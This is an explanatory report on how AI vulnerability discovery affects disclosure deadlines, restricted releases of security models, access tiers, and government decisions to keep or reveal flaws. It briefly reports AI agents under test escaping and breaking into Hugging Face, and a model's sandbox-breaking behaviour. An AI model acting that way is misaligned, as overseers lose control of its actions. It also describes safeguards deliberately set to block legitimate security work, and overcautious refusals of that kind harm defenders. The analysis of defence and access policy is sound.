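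Companies that scan their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to staffing, since companies can assign their own employees while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Better validation may also help. KIberblick, which runs a small search, checks every finding and supplies evidence before reporting it. By its own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports, which cover only 15 projects.

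### Four assumptions behind the 90-day deadline

A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense only if a flaw stays reasonably safe for that long. In spring 2026, security analyst Himanshu Anand argued in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* that flaws no longer do. The Decoder lists the four assumptions he rejects: that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, that anyone else who finds it will take their time, that the software's maker has a head start in writing the patch, and that attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an exploit.

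In April Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy things without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. An employee who handled the reports told him that once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asks how many more people found it and kept quiet, but there is no way to tell from the eleven reports. A mistake in a shop's checkout may also be easier to find than one deep inside an operating system, so other flaws may not be found again as quickly.

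Anthropic's findings show signs of the same pattern. By November its ledger marked about 1,650 entries as duplicates, up from two in September, and VulnCheck concludes that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The ledger doesn't show who found each flaw first, or when, and Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. The jump is consistent with fast rediscovery but doesn't provide a rate for the previous section's calculations.

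A software maker may have very little time to patch a flaw, as two cases in Linux show. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gave attackers full control of machines running almost any version of Linux released since 2017, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers. Dirty Frag, the flaw behind Hyunwoo Kim's broken embargo, followed a week later, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Copy Fail may have drawn researchers to that part of Linux, which would have made it unusually likely that several people would find Dirty Frag.

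Software makers can also lose their head start over attackers gradually. The security firm Wiz used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and reported it on 24 August. According to the timeline quoted by Willison (2026), PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. By then someone had published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code (Hindustan Times, *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*).

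Anand tested the remaining assumption on React, a widely used framework for building websites. He compared its code before and after a set of security patches and, with help from a language model, built a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced people days. Anand is an expert, so this single trial does not show that a beginner could do it. But in November Google described an attack system it had found on an exposed server. The system compared versions of website software, identified what each patch fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that had not updated, without a person approving any of these steps.

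In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, found that attackers may not need a finished patch. He had posted a proposed fix for a web library online for discussion. Willison (2026) reports that someone was probing his website for that type of flaw within about ten minutes, while maintainers normally discuss a fix for a few days and release it within a week or two. When Madhavapeddy tried the attack himself, one AI model refused to help, but another wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

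Bruce Schneier linked to the case in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) and described a "mere rumor" as enough for an AI agent to find an exploit. Madhavapeddy's experiment supports that description. The probes are weaker evidence, because the proposed fix was already public and automated scanners routinely try common types of attack on any website. They do suggest that people watch public code for security fixes that haven't been released yet.

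When several people find the same flaw, a long wait for the patch becomes dangerous, and a shorter deadline may help. Once a fix is visible, the deadline no longer helps, and safety depends on how quickly people install the new version. Keeping the technical details secret for another 30 or 45 days protects users less than it did when working out a flaw from its patch took skill.

### Whether attacks have risen with discoveries

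Individual cases can't show how often any of this happens. The broadest figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026. The researchers compared public records of vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026 with records of which ones attackers had used. They counted entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each known vulnerability, and rated their risk on Google's own scale.

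Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers used 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.5 to 18. Only one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 was seen in an attack.

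Most of the increase came from flaws that already had a patch. Exploited zero-days rose from eight to eleven a month, while other exploited flaws rose from about two and a half to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, but their counts can't establish the cause. August had 22 zero-days, and without it the monthly average for 2026 would be between nine and ten, not much above the previous year's. Even so, an average of eleven means about 88 zero-days in eight months. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for the whole of 2025 and between 60 and 100 in each of the four years before.

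The rise in disclosures probably exaggerates the rise in danger. Automated numbering adds entries without a comparable increase in threats. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* gives Google's example of about 5,000 entries for the Linux kernel, none of which Google saw attackers use as a zero-day. The count also omits some flaws, because cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting a CVE number. Numbering practices don't explain the whole increase, since the number of flaws that Google rated high-risk rose from 131 to 350 a month. Exploitation counts are so small that one campaign, or one vendor's release schedule, can change a month's figure, as Google's researchers warn in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

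It is unclear whether attackers favour the flaws that AI finds. Google judged that half of the likely AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers say this largely reflects where people point their AI tools. One such flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, attracted an attacker within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. But according to CyberScoop (2026), VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in its data. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be 50% higher. VulnCheck's rate is several times Google's, so the two organisations must count attacks differently, and their figures can't be combined.

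Attacks rose during 2026, but discoveries rose more, and the great majority of disclosed flaws were never used in a known attack. These figures don't support the prediction that a sharp rise in AI discoveries would bring an equal rise in attacks. They can't rule out secret use, because a zero-day is counted only after someone detects the attack.

The speed of attacks is harder to measure. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, put the average time to exploit at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. A figure of minus seven days, attributed to Mandiant's M-Trends report, is now circulating. The average can be negative because some attacks start before the patch exists. Suppose attackers use one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 10 days after and a third 20 days after. The average is minus 10 days, even though defenders had 10 and 20 days to install the last two patches.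 One long-running secret attack can therefore lower the average without giving anyone less time to patch.

Recent averages are also too low because some flaws disclosed last month may not be attacked for two years, and the averages can't include those long gaps yet. The averages began falling well before 2026, and in March Mandiant still said that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Charrier and colleagues also saw the gap between disclosure and widespread attacks shrink in 2025, but gave no figure. A better measure would follow all flaws patched in the same month and record what share attackers had used after one day, one week and one month, counting zero-days separately.

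### Choosing the best deadline

Economists studied disclosure deadlines long before AI put pressure on them. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets how long a flaw stays secret and a software maker that decides when to release the patch. A faster patch costs the maker more, while a slower one leaves users exposed for longer. The maker bears only part of its users' losses, so it usually patches later than would be best for everyone. A deadline makes delay more costly for the maker, so it patches sooner.

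As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a patch that takes t days costs the maker 2,025/t thousand dollars, and users lose $1,000 for each day the flaw stays secret, because some attackers find it anyway. The total cost is 2,025/t + t thousand dollars, which reaches its minimum of $90,000 at 45 days. If the maker bears only a quarter of the users' losses, it minimises its own cost, 2,025/t + t/4, by taking 90 days, and the total cost rises to $112,500.

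Now suppose a public body announces a 45-day deadline. After that date every attacker can read about the flaw, and users' losses rise. If they reach at least $4,000 a day, the maker's quarter share is at least $1,000, which is as much as it could save by waiting another day, so it patches on day 45. But if losses rise to only $2,000 a day, the maker still finds it cheaper to wait until about day 64. The total cost is then about $114,000, slightly more than with no deadline. A deadline therefore helps only if it makes the maker patch early enough to offset the extra losses from disclosure.

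AI can make the best disclosure deadline shorter or longer. If rediscovery becomes four times as frequent and losses during the secret period rise in proportion, the best deadline in this example falls from 45 days to about 22. If a flood of reports also makes each patch four times as costly, it returns to 45. Faster searching by attackers is therefore a reason to shorten deadlines only if the cost of producing patches doesn't rise as quickly. Deadlines are also less useful with volunteers, because the threat of publication doesn't give unpaid maintainers more time to write patches.

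The simplified version assumes that the patch ends all losses, as if every user installed it at once. Arora, Telang and Xu also considered patches whose quality varies and affects how many users install them, and found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

### What faster protection costs

When Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, they accepted some risk that details would come out before a patch. In the PHP case, for example, a strict 45-day limit would have expired on 8 October, 13 days before the maintainers had a fix. It might also have persuaded them to acknowledge the report sooner, since they took four weeks to do so. A finder could shorten the deadline for software makers with paid security teams and give volunteers an extension when they are making progress, but would then have to judge which delays are reasonable.

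Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. This removes the embargo for these flaws and lets more people help sort the reports. The policy relies on reporters to judge severity correctly, but first ratings often change, according to Anthropic's figures.

A software maker can also patch a flaw without announcing it. This does little harm to users of a cloud service, because the company updates every copy itself. When the software runs on other people's machines, attackers can still compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, while administrators who see a routine update have no reason to hurry. IBM and Red Hat took a partly private approach when they fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, giving no library names, severity ratings or CVE numbers. Paying customers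 receive fixes adapted to the versions they already run, but everyone else has to wait for the public release, as Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

Automatic updates help most against attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch, because those attackers exploit the delay before users install it. Such updates suit phones and laptops well, but a hospital has more to lose if an update breaks something, and even a correct fix can change a program's timing or make it reject input that used to work. India's computer emergency team advises organisations to fix flaws that attackers are already using on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Companies can move that fast only if they know which machines to treat first. In Tuskira's illustration, a company runs 1,200 copies of a web server with a critical flaw. Only three of them use the faulty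 feature in a vulnerable configuration and are open to the public without other protection, so those three get the emergency patch.

AI can also write the patches. This saves the maintainer design work, but someone still has to check that the change removes the whole flaw and leaves everything else working. The Next Web (2026) reports that a scheme Anthropic announced in August requires a person to review and approve every patch, and that the company is offering $35 million in credits for work that includes patching and automating it. If people remain the slowest part of the process, more proposed patches may move the backlog from writing to reviewing. Removing the review would be faster, but a bad patch sent out automatically could break or weaken every copy of the software at once.

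Finders also need a way to prove that they had a finding without revealing it. After the rumour case, even naming the affected product looks riskier than it did when Google Project Zero began to announce that detail within a week of each report. Anthropic publishes hashes, which give attackers no such hint. Its ledger had 7,349 entries in November. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery after it reports the flaw to the maintainer, then names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, so the company can't quietly remove its mistakes.

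This kind of commitment works only if nobody can guess the text behind the hash. If the text were short and predictable, an attacker could hash many likely versions and look for a match, so such schemes normally add a long random string to it. A matching hash later proves that the text hasn't changed, but not that the flaw is real or that Anthropic reported it promptly. The date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed, so outsiders can rely only on the date they first saw the hash in public.

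## Withholding a model and giving defenders early access

A developer whose model can find thousands of software flaws can control who uses it. In a restricted release, the developer first gives the model to vetted defenders, who search their own software, patch the flaws they find and get the patches installed. If they finish before attackers have an equally good model, those flaws will be gone when the attackers search the same code.

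OpenAI tried a delay of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, which it released in stages from February to November. A browser maker can use a delay to fix its browser, but there was no equivalent fix to protect readers from machine-written text.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code, and for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

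Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

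Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It wanted to release later models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try those safeguards on a less capable model first. It set no date and named no test that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not judge how close they were to being ready.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need capabilities like the model's. The project's 200 or so members would be at most about one in a thousand of them.

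### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started by giving more people access to a less dangerous model. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, verifies applicants' identities and then makes the model refuse fewer of their security requests. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the 40 or so organisations then getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate.

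By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, the website framework. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses, or offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server, but won't aim the exploit at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group responsible for critical infrastructure, also writes the live attack. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

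OpenAI launched a wider set of security products called Daybreak in May and split access into two tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it.

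GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI launched in September, has tighter limits than its predecessors. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, but on Astra they normally get the same safeguards as the public. A member's organisation needs approval for Red to lift these safeguards. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also requires the user to have Red switched on for each request, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model announced on 5 November, requires a separate approval as well as Red. OpenAI warns that buying its products does not guarantee access, and that it considers how far an applicant can strengthen security more broadly. Applying that last criterion means judging who matters, which is hard to reconcile with the position OpenAI took in April.

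### Mythos-class models for the public

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards that blocked dual-use security work. Anthropic had said its safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but it gave up some precision. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the launch settings were deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

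When a user asks Fable 5.2 to build an exploit or run a penetration test, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 60% fewer security blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and considers the safeguards just as robust. If so, most of the earlier blocks fell on harmless requests. But the count alone doesn't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or more permissive.

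In August Anthropic also began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. The product, Claude Security, returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and customers can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Claude Security keeps exploits from customers but still shows them the flaws, so a dishonest customer who scanned the photo library would learn about the missing check just as its maintainer would.

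Since 6 October, people who want the model itself apply for one of three tiers, and Glasswing members have moved to the highest. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
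| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, reviewed jointly with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model. An independent researcher with an identity document can therefore apply to use it for defensive work and expect an answer in two days, but normally can't get reduced refusals on Astra. In April, OpenAI was more open to such researchers than Anthropic was.

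### What the head start is worth

The head start is the time defenders have with a capability before attackers have an equal one. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. If H is the head start, and defenders take F days to find a flaw, P days to patch it and I days to install the patch, the time left over is

margin = H − (F + P + I).

The margin is positive if the patch is on the device before attackers can find the flaw with a model of their own. Otherwise, its size is the number of days attackers have to exploit the flaw before the device is patched.

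The best public evidence on H comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in July 2026 estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task.

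Suppose defenders get access to a model, which finds the missing check in the photo library 30 days later, and the maintainer releases a patch 47 days after that. The phone maker then takes 14 days to get the update onto its phones, and the hospital takes 90. An ordinary company takes 43 days, which Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, gives as the median time to resolve a flaw on a US government list of vulnerabilities already used in attacks. The table counts a month as 30 days.

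| | Find, patch and install | Margin with a 4-month head start | Margin with a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 30 + 47 + 14 = 91 days | +29 days | +119 days |
| Ordinary company | 30 + 47 + 43 = 120 days | 0 | +90 days |
| Hospital | 30 + 47 + 90 = 167 days | −47 days | +43 days |

A four-month head start is long enough to protect the phone but not the hospital, even though the flaw and the patch are the same. The delay still helps despite the negative margin, because the hospital would have been exposed for up to 167 days if everyone had received the model at once. Installing the patch faster would help the hospital more than finding the flaw faster, because finding it takes only 30 of the 167 days.

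The sum is optimistic because it assumes that the flaw stays secret until attackers have an equal model. But the patch comes out on day 77, and attackers can work back from it to the flaw with models they already have. The hospital is then exposed for 90 days, and even the phone for 14, however long the head start lasts. A head start mainly protects against attackers who would have found the flaw by themselves.

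Defenders who get access late have less time. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June started 56 days after the first partners. If the phone maker had also joined on 2 June, its 29-day margin would have become a 27-day shortfall.

H is also uncertain. AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, counted from 7 April, would have put the arrival of an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using its estimate this way, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump that open-weight developers may take longer to repeat. In July, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

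An attacker might not have to wait for an open-weight model, though. AISI counts GPT-5.5, along with Mythos Preview, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but against attackers who could get around them, defenders' head start may have lasted only weeks.

### Whether attackers have the capability anyway

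Critics of the restrictions point out that people found some of the same flaws with public models. Aspen Digital describes how the security engineer Niels Provos replicated Mythos findings with two of Anthropic's public models. He ran them in a harness, software that connects a model to tools, files and memory so it can carry out long tasks. The start-up Aisle claims to have matched or exceeded Mythos on some open-source projects using widely available models. If these accounts are right, withholding Mythos would not have stopped a competent attacker from finding those flaws.

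However, an attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into an exploit, and the models differed more at this step. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6, one of the models Provos used, flaws in the Firefox browser to turn into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. People who replicate a published finding also know that there is something to find.

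Anthropic's figures from November suggest how much models now differ at finding flaws. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tried. That is a real advantage, but at least one other model had found each of the remaining flaws.

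Outsiders also reportedly gained access to Mythos. Any restricted release runs this risk, which grows with the number of organisations admitted. Suppose each organisation has a one in a thousand chance every month of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in four months is then 18% with 50 organisations and 55% with 200. Admitting more defenders protects more software but makes it more likely that their head start ends early.

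Developers can limit the damage from a stolen account by cutting off its access, because the model stays on their servers. Anthropic requires organisations in its two upper tiers to run background checks, use phishing-resistant logins and control outgoing network traffic. It also logs members' use of the model by default. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. These measures work against someone using another person's password, but they would not help if someone stole the model's parameters. The developer could not recall the stolen model, just as it could not recall an open-weight model.

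The announcement itself may have helped rivals by showing them that such a model was possible and worth building. OpenAI can't have needed that information, because nobody trains a model like GPT-5.5 in two weeks, but developers further behind may have learned more. Still, Anthropic could hardly have recruited 50 organisations in secret, and defenders outside the project needed a warning too. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told company boards to prepare within months rather than years. Access to a model also helps a rival more than an announcement does, because the rival can train its own model on the outputs.

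A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, by the developer Willison (2026), called this "a great way to build buzz" but judged the caution justified. Willison had traced one of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, to code about 27 years old, and he quoted maintainers who had begun to receive good AI-written reports instead of worthless ones. He wrote on the day of the announcement, before some Mythos findings disappointed maintainers such as Daniel Stenberg of curl. AISI's tests are better evidence because the institute does not sell the model. Anthropic may well have wanted both the publicity and the delay, but its motives don't affect what the model can do.

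### Who stays exposed, and who decides

People without access still benefit when members fix shared software. If a Glasswing partner repairs a photo library, a clinic in a country with no members gets the same patch. The clinic gets no such help with its own booking system or with a program that only local companies use.

Some applicants can't join however good their security is. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include the laws of the country where an organisation works and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each rule blocks a plausible route to misuse, but together they exclude honest defenders in countries whose governments Anthropic does not trust, including some who protect hospitals.

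Refusals can also hurt a well-known company during an attack. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Aspen Digital concludes that, before an incident, organisations need to have a capable model in place that doesn't depend on another company's rules. Early approval for a trusted-access tier might also have helped, but only if it covered the right model and someone had switched on the access.

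Researchers make a similar complaint about Daybreak Blue. They say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch's reporting. They are right that attackers don't have to apply for access. But Blue members get a stronger model, though a restricted one, and while open-weight models lag behind it, members may still have an advantage on tasks that the safeguards allow.

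The developers make all these choices. Axios reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank that gets access can fix its systems months before a competitor without it, and the competitor may never learn why it was left out. Anthropic now publishes a description of the evidence it wants from applicants and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It also reserves the right to withdraw access for violations at its sole discretion. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

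### Public rules or broad release

In a paper published by Aspen Digital, four employees of the cable company Comcast propose taking decisions about early access away from individual developers. Their scheme, "Responsible Advanced Access", is modelled on coordinated disclosure. They see three dangers in letting each developer decide. A developer doesn't know what software every industry runs, so it may overlook whole sectors. Unexplained choices distort competition and create mistrust. And releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them adds to the risk.

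Under the Comcast group's proposal, public rules would set who is eligible, what members must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates it, and who defines and enforces the terms. Eligibility would depend on how much harm an organisation's failure would do, or on whether its technology made it well placed to find important flaws. Members would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned. Nobody would have to publish technical details, and the group believes the scheme needs no licences or heavy regulation.

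Comcast would probably do well under these criteria because it runs communications networks, one of the sectors the group says a developer might miss, though that doesn't make the criteria wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have since answered the first two questions for their own models. Public rules would add most by setting the order in which defenders get access, since a delay of 56 days can turn a positive margin negative. The proposal is weaker on enforcement, because a developer could ignore rules that aren't legally binding. The coordinating bodies it names are also all American, so the excluded countries would have no more say than they have now.

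The other Aspen Digital paper, which describes the replications by Provos and Aisle, goes further and argues for distributing the tools widely. It says that restrictions achieve less as open-weight models catch up, and that they bind only the people who obey them. Defenders have lawful access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people than attackers, but they can't use these advantages without capable models. The paper recommends that the US government give operators of critical infrastructure a catalogue of models and harnesses, with training and worked examples.

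It also warns that handing out models without people who can check the results produces "noise without signal". Maintainers were already receiving reports of flaws faster than they could fix them, and ten thousand new users scanning the same open-source libraries would make that worse. Broad access makes more sense for organisations that scan their own code, because their findings don't go to volunteers. The case is weaker for tools that build exploits against other people's software while patches take months to install. Both companies' current access tiers roughly follow this division, although OpenAI's restrictions on Astra keep its strongest general model from many of the defenders who would use it on their own code.

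## How governments decide to keep, report or reveal a capability

A company that restricts access to a model still wants the flaws it finds to be patched, but a government may want some of them to stay open. Suppose an intelligence agency is the first to find the missing check in the photo library from the invented example. The agency can use the flaw, keep it for later, report it to the maintainer, or let a rival know it has a way in.

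If the agency uses the flaw, it might send a foreign general a photograph that exploits it to read his messages. The agency gets intelligence at once, but the general's security staff may find the photograph, work out how the attack operates and copy it. If the agency saves the flaw for a crisis, its own country's phones and hospitals stay exposed, and someone else may find the flaw first. Reporting the flaw protects those phones and hospitals, but it also protects the general. In January 2020 the US National Security Agency (NSA) reported a flaw in Windows 10. According to *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021), attackers could have used it to read encrypted web traffic and pass off malware as Microsoft's own code.

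Letting a rival know about a capability may deter it, but the rival may then search its systems until it finds the flaw. An agency can also combine these choices, for instance by using a flaw to spy for a year and then reporting it.

American officials have long defended keeping some flaws secret with the idea of "nobody but us", meaning that a flaw is safe to keep if no other state has the skill or computing power to exploit it. AI makes this approach riskier because it depends on others being slow to find the same flaw.

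### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret or report it. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The process began in 2010 and was secret at first. The White House published its charter in November 2017, and Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed the reversal of that secrecy in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*. Under the charter, disclosure is the default unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

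A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that holds it submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation. If one objects, the agencies involved have seven business days to look for a compromise, after which the case goes to the Equities Review Board. The board meets monthly and decides by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should normally tell the software's maker within seven business days. The board reconsiders every year any flaw it has chosen to keep.

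The board has ten members: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through Justice. The health department and software makers have no seats.

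The charter sets out four groups of criteria. The first concerns defence: how widely people use the product, how likely a rival is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. The second concerns the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. The remaining two cover the harm to American companies and to foreign relations if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. For the photo library, wide use in phones and hospitals would favour disclosure, and the general's messages would count against it. Because the charter doesn't weight the criteria, two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

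Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows exceptions for certain sensitive operations and for agreements in which an agency has promised a foreign partner or a private seller not to disclose a flaw. The agency then keeps its own record of the flaw and informs the board's chair, under rules in a classified annex. A purchase had already bypassed review in 2016, when the FBI paid a contractor to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The law professor Amy Gaudion, writing around 2021, cited an estimate that the NSA had budgeted $25.1 million for buying zero-days in 2013, and warned that purchases could exempt so many flaws that the policy would have little effect.

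Few figures are public. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, but it didn't give the total. According to Fortune (2016), the researcher Jason Healey used interviews, budgets and public documents to estimate that the agency held only dozens, while most of his audience had guessed hundreds. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first annual count to become public. The government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, including 29 that were new to the review process and ten that had been through it in an earlier year. The count omits vulnerabilities the government kept, so it doesn't show what share of the cases decided that year ended in disclosure. That share would be about 91% if the government kept four and 50% if it kept 39.

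Congress receives an annual classified report. Gaudion wanted it to include how many flaws were kept, why, and for how long. Gaudion also wanted a civilian agency to take over the secretariat from the NSA, which has an interest in keeping flaws. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) likewise found too little accountability and public trust. Outsiders cannot judge the board's decisions from the published figures, but these criticisms do not prove that the decisions are bad.

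### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known flaw the NSA kept secret was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker take control of a machine over a network without anyone clicking on anything. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the *Washington Post* (2017) reported that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence, while some officials worried about what would happen if the agency lost control of it.

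In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the EternalBlue exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. In June a second worm, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused billions of dollars in damage. The United States later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

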